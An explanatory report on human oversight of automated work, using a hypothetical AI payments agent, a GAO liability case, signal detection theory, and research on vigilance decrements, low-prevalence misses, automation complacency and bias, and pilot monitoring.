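# Human Monitoring and Human Accountability in Automated Workflows

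## What it means to watch a process and to answer for it

Human oversight of automation means giving a person some duty over work that a machine carries out. Factories, cockpits and payment offices have had such people for decades. Organisations now also assign people to oversee AI agents, systems built on an AI model that take a series of actions, such as running commands or sending payments, to reach a goal. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Strictly, the term means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect, but people use it for almost any human presence. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth calls it a catch-all term that provides reassurance and lets the technical discussion carry on.

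Monitoring a process means watching it as it runs to notice and stop errors. Being accountable for it means having to explain the outcome and bear the consequences, whether or not one watched it happen.

### Four jobs in one payments office

Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends the money. It makes 10,000 payments a month, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, for example because it goes to the wrong supplier or settles a bill the company has already paid. That makes ten wrong payments a month. Over twenty working days, the agent sends 500 payments a day, roughly one a minute, and makes a wrong one about every second day.

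A person could do four different jobs here. She could watch the payments continuously on a screen, with a button to halt the agent. She could approve each action, answering an approval prompt to allow or refuse each payment before it goes out. She could inspect samples, checking 500 payments against the paperwork at the end of the month. Or she could answer for the outcome, in which case she would have to explain what happened and take the consequences when a supplier complains or the auditors arrive.

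Watching a process, approving its steps, auditing it and answering for it are separate jobs, and a person can do one without the others. A contractor on the night shift can watch the screen without approving anything, and may never have to answer for the month's losses. A clerk can click through every approval prompt while someone else has to pay for the mistakes. An auditor who checks a sample of February's payments in March did not see them go out and cannot stop them. A finance director can answer for all 10,000 payments without having looked at one. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux described human oversight as something people do while a system is running, either "in the loop" or, where an agent acts on its own recommendations, "on the loop". By that definition, watching and approving both count as oversight, but sampling after the month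 has closed does not.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US research agency, once paid $115,691 to the wrong firm, in a case that shows the split between watching a process and answering for it. *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994), a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes what happened. In December 1990 NSF awarded a contract to the Aerospace Corporation, but a program officer wrote down the code of a different firm, the Aerospace Research Corporation. When the contractor later sent in its voucher, a voucher examiner compared it with the contract file and typed the contract number and amount into an automated payment system, which retrieved the payee for the wrong code. A certifying officer, the official who signs for payments, then checked that the total matched the voucher and that there was money to cover it. He handled between 3,000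 and 4,000 payments a month, and NSF's procedures did not require him to check names and addresses.

So the examiner looked at the individual voucher, but the certifying officer, who had not compared the payee with anything, owed the government the money.

### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, is one form of accountability. The rule for certifying officers is an unusually pure example. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes the official responsible for repaying a payment that is incorrect because of an inaccurate certificate, whether or not the official was careless. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may later relieve the official if the certificate rested on official records and the official could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence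 and inquiry".

GAO granted that relief to the NSF officer. It reasoned that examining the documents behind every payment would have been an undue burden at that volume, and that he had no reason to suspect the system.

The third concept, moral responsibility, is whether a person deserves blame, given what he knew and could have done. The certifying officer seems to have deserved none, even while he was liable. The program officer who wrote down the wrong code is a more likely candidate for blame, but the repayment rule does not apply to program officers.

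People can also be held accountable without being financially liable. JFMIP's *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a report from a joint programme of US budget, treasury, personnel and audit agencies, argued that it was unrealistic to hold only the signing officers accountable when many other people ran the systems those officers relied on. It proposed that if these people's negligence caused a bad payment, they could be dismissed, suspended, demoted or reprimanded, but would not have to repay the Treasury.

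Legal liability depends more on what a person signs than on what he sees. In a decision about the Coast Guard's finance centre, GAO held that certifying individual vouchers carries personal liability, while confirming the number and total of the vouchers on a schedule is "simply a check". One officer may do both. Under the U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies*, an agency may audit vouchers by statistical sample. An official who relies on the sample in good faith is not liable for an improper payment on a voucher outside it, provided that he and the agency's head diligently try to recover the money. An officer who relies on an automated payment system keeps the same basic duty, and GAO asks whether the reliance was reasonable and looks for documents that show the system works.

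This report tests the claim that people are bad at watching a mostly reliable process for rare errors, so a person whose job is to watch adds little protection. According to this claim, people should instead use evidence about the process as a whole to decide whether it may go ahead, and then answer for the result.

A decision of that kind is a release decision, which lets a whole process, plan or batch go ahead without anyone watching each step. The idea is older than AI agents. JFMIP had already concluded that signing officers could no longer verify each payment, and wanted a named "System Assurance Officer" to tell them whether they could trust the payment system as a whole. NSF responded to its $115,691 mistake by adding a check on individual vouchers, which required examiners to compare the payee's name and address across the records. This again meant approving single items, but examiners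 now had something much more specific to look for.

### How to measure a watcher

"People watch badly" is a claim about detection, which psychologists have a standard way to measure, called signal detection theory. The theory applies whenever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart, here wrong payments and good ones. Stopping a wrong payment is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and stopping a good payment is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong payments the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good payments she stops.

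In this example, the reviewer has a hit rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 14% comes from an experiment with people approving a coding agent's commands, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic gave no matching false-alarm rate, so the 1% is an assumption. The experiment also involved commands rather than invoices, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

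| In one month | She stops it | She lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 1.4 (hits) | 8.6 (misses) | 10 |
| Good payments | 99.9 (false alarms) | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

She catches about one of the ten errors and needlessly stops about 100 payments. Plain accuracy is a useless score, because she judges 98.9% of the payments correctly, while a colleague who approves everything without checking gets 99.9% right.

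Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a hit rate might be low. Imagine that each payment gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Good payments vary in this, and so do wrong ones, but the wrong ones look more suspicious on average. She stops a payment when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the two averages lie, and the response criterion is where she has put the threshold, in other words how much evidence she needs before reporting an error. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

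d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. A d′ of 0 means that she cannot tell wrong payments from good ones. The criterion c is 0 when she leans neither way and positive when she leans towards letting payments through. Both formulas assume that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, which is convenient but not always true.

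For the reviewer, z(0.14) is −1.08, so d′ = −1.08 + 2.33 = 1.25, and c = 1.70. She has some ability to spot a bad invoice but leans very strongly towards approving.

Now suppose her manager tells her to be more careful. If she moves all the way to a neutral criterion and her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate rises to 73%, and she catches seven of the ten errors. But her false-alarm rate rises to 27%, and she stops some 2,700 good payments a month. To catch nine in ten errors while still stopping only 1% of good payments, she would need a d′ of 3.6, nearly three times what she has, and a change of attitude will not give her that. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a parallel from the courtroom, where a judge's definition of reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

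### Why rare errors are hard to catch and hard to count

Before the reviewer looks at a payment, the odds are 999 to 1 that it is fine. That is why, even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, she wrongly stops about 70 good payments for every bad one she catches. If she tired of these false alarms and decided to stop only payments that were more likely bad than good, she would need evidence more than 999 times as likely to come from a bad payment as from a good one. With a d′ of 1.25, and assuming the normal curves hold exactly, fewer than one bad payment in a million would provide such evidence. Following her rule correctly would therefore mean approving practically everything.

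Real people drift the same way, though less drastically. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that was present either about half the time or in 1% to 30% of cases. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported bigger effects, a common sign of publication bias. The measured shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which a payments reviewer seldom learns.

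None of those comparisons went below 1%, but the payments example is at 0.1%. Mitroff and Biggs's *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* provides the nearest evidence, using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search bags for forbidden objects. Players did very poorly on the rarest items. It is unclear how far this finding applies to invoices, but it is not encouraging.

Because errors are rare, it is also hard to measure how good the reviewer is. She sees ten errors a month. If her true hit rate is 14%, she will catch none of them in about 22% of months, and then z(0) is minus infinity and d′ has no usable value. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a standard correction, which adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one trial to each total. Her estimated d′ is then 0.63 in a month with no catches, 1.23 in a month with one and 1.58 in a month with two,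 so a single invoice can change the estimate substantially. Even a full year of data, with 120 errors, only narrows her hit rate to between 8% and 20%.

All of this assumes that somebody knows about the errors she missed, but nothing signals a missed error. NSF learned of its wrong payment in November 1991, when the Aerospace Corporation called to ask where its money was. Sampling often fails to reveal such errors too. Even a flawless inspector who rechecks a random 500 of the 10,000 payments each month will find no errors in six months out of ten.

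The obvious solution is to plant errors and see whether the overseer catches them. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux said that giving an overseer good instructions proves little until someone tests whether she follows them, and that testing is slow and expensive compared with ticking a box. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports run such tests. Many countries require software that projects fictitious guns and explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, and US screeners who fall below a monthly standard go back for training.

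A payments office could do the same with fake invoices, but planting 100 of them in a month would make errors about eleven times as common, so the reviewer would no longer be working under normal conditions. Becker and colleagues found that when they scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary trials, students caught more of the real targets too. Planting targets can therefore improve detection, but it makes it harder to measure how the reviewer does on an ordinary day. When the students had two different letters to look for, the improvement was mainly for whichever letter the experimenters had planted more often, so a reviewer drilled on fake duplicate bills may be no better at noticing a payment to the wrong Aerospace.

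## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips indicating German submarines. Radar operators worked eight-hour shifts, according to Noyes's short history of vigilance research. The crews were well trained and had obvious reasons to care, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and the experiments he published in 1948 began the laboratory study of monitoring.

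### The clock test

Mackworth's task imitated the sweep of a radar. Each person sat alone in front of a plain white face, on which a six-inch pointer moved round in small steps, one per second. The only other event was an occasional double step, which the person had to report. Anyone who looked away during a double step missed it for good, because the pointer moved on a second later.

Accounts differ on how often the double jumps came. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. The second figure fits better with PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments, which reports that signals made up just over half a percent of all steps. Either way, Mackworth's watchers had a signal to catch about every two minutes, whereas the reviewer in the payments office has one wrong payment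 to catch every two days.

The standard watch lasted two hours. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research for tank crews, detection accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. The initial drop was modest, but it came within the first half hour of what would be an eight-hour shift for a radar operator.

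Mackworth then changed the conditions. People who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it improved sharply when the message came after an hour and told them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft, and Mackworth warned them to expect more signals once it entered a danger zone, but the warning made no difference.

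A phone call helped people keep watch, but knowing that the moment was dangerous did not. The caller also encouraged them, so the experiment does not show whether the interruption or the encouragement helped. In *Perception and Communication*, the British psychologist Broadbent (1958) adds that benzedrine, an amphetamine, kept performance steady for the whole watch, while dummy tablets had no effect.

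### How large the loss is, and how fast it comes

In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) plotted the results of 37 later studies on common graphs. For signals that stayed in one place, such as a flash of light, he found that the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving displays like Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. At least half of the final loss comes within the first 15 minutes, so studies that report results in half-hour blocks do not show the steepest part of the curve.

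This curve is an average, and individuals rarely follow it closely, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The decline also varies with ability. Broadbent reports that people who made few mistakes at the start of the clock test declined little, while those who made many got much worse.

When targets are scarce, the loss can be far bigger than the one Mackworth found. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) describes an experiment in which people watched a display in blocks of less than two minutes. When a block held 16 targets, they missed 29% of them at first and about 17% after a few blocks. When it held two, they missed 40% at first and 76% by the last block. With only two targets per block the individual figures are imprecise, but people clearly improved with practice when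 targets were common and got worse as they wore down when targets were rare.

In some monitoring tasks, performance doesn't decline over time. One of Broadbent's tests asked people to watch twenty dials and act if any showed a dangerous reading, which stayed visible until they responded. They were as quick at the end as at the beginning. In another experiment in his book, a colleague, Fraser, had people look for an oversized circle in a series of circles. Detection declined when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two.

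That is only partly reassuring for a reviewer whose invoices stay on the screen until she deals with them, because performance can be poor throughout a session without declining. Broadbent describes listeners who showed no decline but needed far louder sounds throughout than people who were expecting a sound.

### Lost sensitivity, stricter criterion or no attention at all

When a watcher's hit rate falls during a session, either her sensitivity (d′) has dropped or her response criterion (c) has risen.

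*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes the first attempts to test whether sensitivity declines during sustained attention, made in 1963 by two teams that reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more cautious while their sensitivity held steady. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found that sensitivity fell when people watched a smoothly moving clock hand that occasionally paused.

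In 1979 Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity (d′) falls only when events come fast and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. To test this, he played people sounds for three 15-minute periods, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone buried in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to decide. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which they could judge only from memory. In all four combinations of task and rate, people reported fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms as time passed, as one would expect from a stricter criterion for reporting a target. But sensitivity fell only for the memory task at the fast rate.

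A much larger body of evidence later supported this result only in part. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, and compared people's sensitivity in the first and last periods of a watch. The average standardised drop was 0.71, a fairly large effect, and sensitivity fell in most kinds of task. Memory tasks with simple sensory signals showed a bigger loss when events came fast (0.72) than when they came slowly (0.38), as Parasuraman would predict. But slow sensory tasks that required no memory showed a loss of 0.91, which he would not predict, although this figure came from only seven conditions.

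Many of these figures are hard to trust because false alarms are too rare to measure accurately. If a watcher's hit rate falls from 84% to 69% only because he has become more cautious, his false-alarm rate should fall too, say from 0.1% to under 0.02%. Over a thousand ordinary events, that is a drop from about one false alarm to none, which few experiments could detect. If the analyst enters 0.1% both times, d′ appears to drop from 4.1 to 3.6, although the watcher can tell signals from ordinary events as well as before.

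Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and tested it with a word task in which people had to report four-legged animals. For one group, they added lures, which were animals without four legs, to tempt people into false alarms. When they analysed only the real targets and the lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the method and the theory. They also argued that Thomson's team neglected much of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

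A third possibility is that the watcher has temporarily stopped paying attention. During such a lapse she produces neither hits nor false alarms, so researchers using the two standard formulas cannot distinguish it from a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. They can separate the three explanations by varying signal strength and plotting the detection rate against it. If the watcher becomes more cautious, the whole curve shifts toward stronger signals. If she loses sensitivity, the curve becomes shallower. If she lapses, the maximum detection rate drops, because she misses even the most obvious signals when she is not looking.

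The first study to use this method found all three changes. Other researchers applied it to a large existing dataset that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and found that lapses explained the apparent loss. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies have supported only the changes in caution and lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, likewise attribute the decline in their task to a shift in criterion. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be a mistake to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every kind of monitoring task, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

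Parasuraman's fast tasks had an event every two and a half seconds or less, whereas the agent makes about one payment a minute, so caution and lapses look like the main worries for the payments office. Lapses are worse because a reviewer with a strict criterion will still stop a payment that looks outrageous, but one whose attention has wandered may let it through.

### Why attention fades

The oldest explanation for the decline is that watching is too easy, so people become drowsy or bored. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued instead that watching is hard mental work that drains a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can restore it. As one of the main pieces of evidence, Grier (2003) cites the high scores people give vigilance tasks, just after doing them, on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Harder tasks also tend to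 produce steeper declines, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse.

The effect of event timing supports the same conclusion. When events arrive at regular intervals, people can rest briefly in between. The National Academies' review describes experiments that removed those rests by making the timing irregular, and people did worse. The workload scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Forcing oneself to keep looking at something boring is also hard work, so high scores fit the boredom theory nearly as well.

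Modern versions of that theory add that when attention leaves the task it must turn to something else, usually the watcher's own thoughts. People report more off-task thinking as a session goes on. In some experiments they do worse on an easy watching task alone than when they also have a second task, which is hard to explain if the problem is overload. But keeping people busy is not enough to prevent the decline. Broadbent describes a version of the clock test in which people pressed one key for every normal step and another for every double jump, and their detection declined just as before.

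Both too little and too much mental load may impair sustained attention. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under light and heavy load but held steady under moderate load, though they add that this result does not always replicate.

A third explanation, the opportunity-cost account, is that people continually weigh the value of staying on a task against the value of turning to something else, though not necessarily consciously. Their attention gradually shifts away from a task that is almost never rewarding. (Economists have a more deliberate version, in which a checker works out that checking is not worth the trouble.) On this account, performance should recover as soon as the task becomes more worthwhile, and rewards during a watch do improve detection, but only briefly. Mackworth's phone call fits as well, since it is hard to see how a call could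 have restored mental energy that had run out. Defenders of the energy explanation reply that brain cells may hold a reserve that they release only when the effort seems worth it, but the evidence for this is still thin.

None of these accounts directly explains why people become more cautious. The best candidate is expectation. Experimenters usually train people with many signals in a short time, so people begin the real watch expecting too many and then adjust. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, reports that newly trained operators showed less decline when their training had contained few signals. She also describes a possible vicious circle, in which a cautious watcher reports fewer signals, concludes that signals are rarer than she thought, and becomes more cautious still. But Broadbent raised a good objection to treating expectation as the full explanation. If people had learned on Monday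 how rare the signals were, they should have started at the right level on Thursday, but the decline happened again.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still lists the cause of the vigilance decrement among the field's central open questions, after more than 75 years of research. The competing theories have conflicting implications for the design of monitoring jobs, because a watcher whose mental resources are running out needs less to do, while a bored one needs more.

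### When the target stays in view but is rare

Most vigilance experiments use signals that disappear, whereas an invoice or an X-ray stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) treats this as an important difference, since screeners can look at a complex image for as long as they like. Their main problem is that there is rarely anything to find.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested in 2005 whether people miss more targets when targets are rare, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When half of the bags contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only one bag in a hundred did, they missed 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists many other search tasks in which researchers have since found the same pattern, including reading mammograms and detecting skin lesions and driving hazards.

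One explanation is haste. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that people who keep answering "nothing there" can get into the habit of answering quickly, sometimes before they have found a target that is present. Haste cannot be the full explanation, though, because Wolfe's group forced people to slow down and the problem remained. The criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues measured probably contributes too.

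Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and measured how often their minds wandered. If they are right, keeping the image on the screen helps prevent misses less than one might hope, because a searcher with all the time she needs may still look without taking much in.

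*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the misses, including having two people do the same search, slowing people down, and mixing common targets in with rare ones. Detection of the rare targets rose only when the group added short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. False alarms rose too, so the bursts probably made people more willing to report a target without making them much better at recognising one.

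In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the experimenters rewarded some targets more than others, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

Peter Hancock, a human factors psychologist, has argued that experimenters largely create the vigilance decrement themselves. He calls it iatrogenic, the medical term for an illness caused by treatment. People do not naturally stare at a dull display for two hours, but experimenters make them do it with nothing at stake and then measure how poorly they perform.

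Teichner had raised a related worry decades earlier. He complained that the studies gave people too little practice and no lasting reason to try, and he suspected that motivation fell with every session. He admitted that his evidence was his own experience as a subject. Hancock's view also has some support from work that people care about. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not decline over time. But mammograms also stay in view until the reader moves on, so the study does not show that high stakes made the difference.

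In reply, Hemmerich and colleagues point to declines in realistic settings, such as automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The original radar crews also count against the objection, since they were hunting submarines in wartime and Mackworth went to the laboratory only because they were already failing. Resentment of the experimenter also cannot easily explain similar declines in animals. Klein and Feltmate describe jumping spiders whose responses fall off with time much as people's do, and decline less when they are given caffeine.

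Hancock's objection is a weaker defense of human monitoring than it might seem, because a company that pays someone to watch an AI agent also imposes a dull task on a person who would not have chosen it. If imposing the task is what harms performance, it will do so in the office too. His argument instead suggests giving watchers more control over the job. People detect more when they set their own pace, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* found that people with more intrinsic interest in the task missed fewer targets.

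### Breaks, feedback and planted signals

Breaks have the clearest support of any remedy. Mackworth's half-hour rest restored performance completely, and much shorter rests can work. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a similar clock while also responding to flashes of light. Without breaks, their detection rate fell and their reactions slowed. A 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Breaks only restore people to their starting level, so a reviewer who catches 14% of errors at the start of the morning will catch at most that share after lunch.

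In the clock test, telling people how they were doing prevented the decline. But in searches for rare targets, feedback was associated with a larger criterion shift, probably because accurate feedback also teaches people how rare the targets are. A payments office could give full feedback only if it already knew which payments were wrong, and it would then have little need for a reviewer.

Planting test signals avoids that problem, because whoever plants them knows the answers. Planted signals helped the students Becker and colleagues tested. In breast screening, the more useful comparison is with double reading, where two people read every image, which many programmes might do anyway. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading.

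Gawron lists sample signals and false signals among the remedies that have reduced the vigilance decrement, but she is wary of using them in practice. False alarms added to keep people awake can mislead them about the state of the system, and irrelevant signals make them much slower to respond to real ones.

Training works well provided that the error always looks the same. In an experiment in the National Academies' review, people practised the same detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable for the whole watch. Such training would suit a reviewer who only had to spot one familiar kind of duplicate bill, but an AI agent can also make mistakes that nobody has practised finding.

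## Simulator experiments with people supervising automation

Someone who supervises a machine usually has other work too, unlike the people in Mackworth's clock test, who only had to watch. Checking the machine takes time away from that work. She also expects the machine to succeed, because it nearly always has. When it does fail, she has to notice, work out what went wrong and take over. According to the National Academies' review, the engineer Thomas Sheridan in 1970 described the change to this kind of work as a shift from active to supervisory control.

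Psychologists use simulators to study how people supervise automation. These range from a few gauges on a desktop computer to a full-motion copy of an airliner's cockpit. Researchers can make the automation fail on purpose and count how many people notice.

### Complacency

Much of the later research builds on an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). People flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a target and switched pumps to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. They also had to oversee a set of engine gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, an automated routine was supposed to detect the malfunction and correct it. If it failed to, the person had to notice and press a key.

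Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute period. For some people the automated routine always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People whose automation kept switching caught about 82% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those whose automation stayed at one level caught about 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

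On average, people in the two conditions had the same number of malfunctions to find, so the difference did not come from one group having more practice or more reminders. The predictability of the automation seems to have mattered. Once people had formed an opinion of a routine that never changed, they apparently stopped checking it, even when it missed seven of every 16 malfunctions.

In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the malfunctions, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the people in the first experiment could see the failures when they looked, but the joystick and the fuel pumps drew their attention away from the gauges.

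Psychologists call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. The human factors researcher Neville Moray pointed out that to show someone was complacent, one has to say how often she should have checked. A person with three tasks will sometimes miss a failure even if she divides her attention sensibly. The 1993 experiment gives only a rough answer. People with switching automation found more than twice as many failures while doing the same three tasks, which suggests that the others could have checked more often.

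In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Even the better routine in the 1993 experiment failed twice every ten minutes, a rate that would be unacceptable in a payments system. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a follow-up in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. When people had all three tasks to do, only about half noticed the failure. They were also less likely to notice it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

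An experiment like this can measure what share of people catch a failure, but not any individual's sensitivity or response criterion, because each person produces only one hit or one miss. It resembles the payments office more than the 1993 experiment did, although errors in the office are even rarer.

### Automation bias

The automation in those experiments acted by itself, but many systems advise a person who then decides. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to study what they called automation bias, which is relying on an automated recommendation, or on the absence of one, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

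Relying on automation can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose a payments office uses a program to screen invoices and warn the reviewer about suspicious ones. If the program misses a duplicate bill and the reviewer approves it, even though the earlier payment is on file, she makes an error of omission. If the program flags a good invoice as fraudulent and she blocks it, even though the paperwork is in order, she makes an error of commission.

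In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without such an aid. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and the experimenters told them so. On a few occasions, the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. On a few other occasions, the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time.

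These percentages cover only the events that the aid got wrong, so they do not show whether it helped overall. But the students evidently did not use the aid as an addition to their own checks, because a student who checked the gauges as before and also used the aid would have missed no more events than a student without one.

Airline pilots made the same errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had 25 pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes quietly failed to carry out an instruction, such as loading a new altitude. The pilots missed a little over half of these failures. Telling some pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. The pilots who saw a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, even though the simulator showed none of the other signs a real fire would produce.

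The decision to act on such weak evidence may have been reasonable, because an airliner can fly with one engine off, whereas ignoring a real fire could be fatal. However, about two thirds of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. When an organisation asks its reviewers why they approved something, they may likewise sincerely describe checks they never made.

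In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested students alone and in pairs, and found that pairs were just as likely to miss what the aid missed and to follow it when it was wrong. A later study with professional crews also found no advantage in having a second crew member. If each member of a pair independently had a 59% chance of responding to an event, at least one of them would respond 83% of the time. But two people who rely on the same aid tend to miss the same things, and each may leave the checking to the other. When an airliner crashed on its approach to San Francisco in 2013, none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft had slowed to an unsafe speed, although an instrument directly in front of them showed it.

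### Pilots whose job is to monitor

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so absorbed by a burned-out indicator light that they did not notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Afterwards, airlines made monitoring an official job by redefining the two pilots' roles as the "pilot flying", who operates the controls, and the "pilot monitoring", who watches for problems and occasionally helps.

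In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how well pilots monitor a flight. They put sixteen airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in NASA's full-motion Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' main monitoring task was to make a standard callout as the aircraft descended to each assigned altitude, about every five or six minutes. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter sitting behind them asked whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else.

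The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, even though the callouts were for routine events that everyone in the cockpit expected. Only one pilot made all nine of his. Performance did not decline over time, but each flight segment lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, and other duties kept interrupting the monitoring. These interruptions also led to missed callouts. Pilots made 82% of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment.

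When asked what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 36% of the time. The experimenters avoided asking when a callout was due, because the question might have reminded the pilot to make it. They relied instead on the pilot's next answer, given up to about two minutes later.

During arrivals, when one altitude followed straight after another, this measure gave the expected result. Pilots who next reported thinking about the flight had made 91% of their callouts, against 68% for those whose thoughts were elsewhere. During approaches, which had natural gaps between altitudes, pilots thinking about the flight had made 70% and the others 92%. Casner and Schooler's explanation is that pilots often saved their daydreaming for moments when they had nothing to call out, because they knew they could relax just after making a callout.

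Of the 35 misses, 15 came while the pilot was busy with another duty. After another eight, the pilot next reported thinking about something else, and the remaining 12 had neither explanation. Six of the first 15 were also followed by a report of off-task thoughts, bringing that total to 14 of the 35. That is 40%, hardly more than the 36% across all the checks. Mind wandering was common, but interruptions explain the misses much better.

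A missed callout is also a mild failure, since a pilot may see the altitude and not say it. Casner and Schooler chose the measure because airline training departments treat it as a sign of how well a pilot monitors in general.

Casner and Schooler also compared the pilot flying with the pilot monitoring. When the autopilot is at its highest setting, both pilots are in effect watching the automation, and an outsider might struggle to tell their roles apart. Pilots reported off-task thoughts in 21% of checks when they were the pilot flying and 41% when they were the pilot monitoring, though they had similar amounts of free time in both roles. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role may make a pilot feel less involved. If so, being in charge of a flight keeps a pilot more attentive than being told to watch it. But the pilot flying also had the controls, so the comparison does not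 separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of operating the controls.

### Losing track of the situation

Someone who notices a failure may still be unable to deal with it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people use complex systems, defines situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A person who has been watching a machine do a task may have to build up this awareness from nothing during the failure, whereas a person who has been doing the task by hand already has it.

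Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. People made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The experimenters varied how much the system did, from nothing to making every decision. The system then failed, and everyone had to continue by hand. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people process information less deeply when they receive decisions than when they make them.

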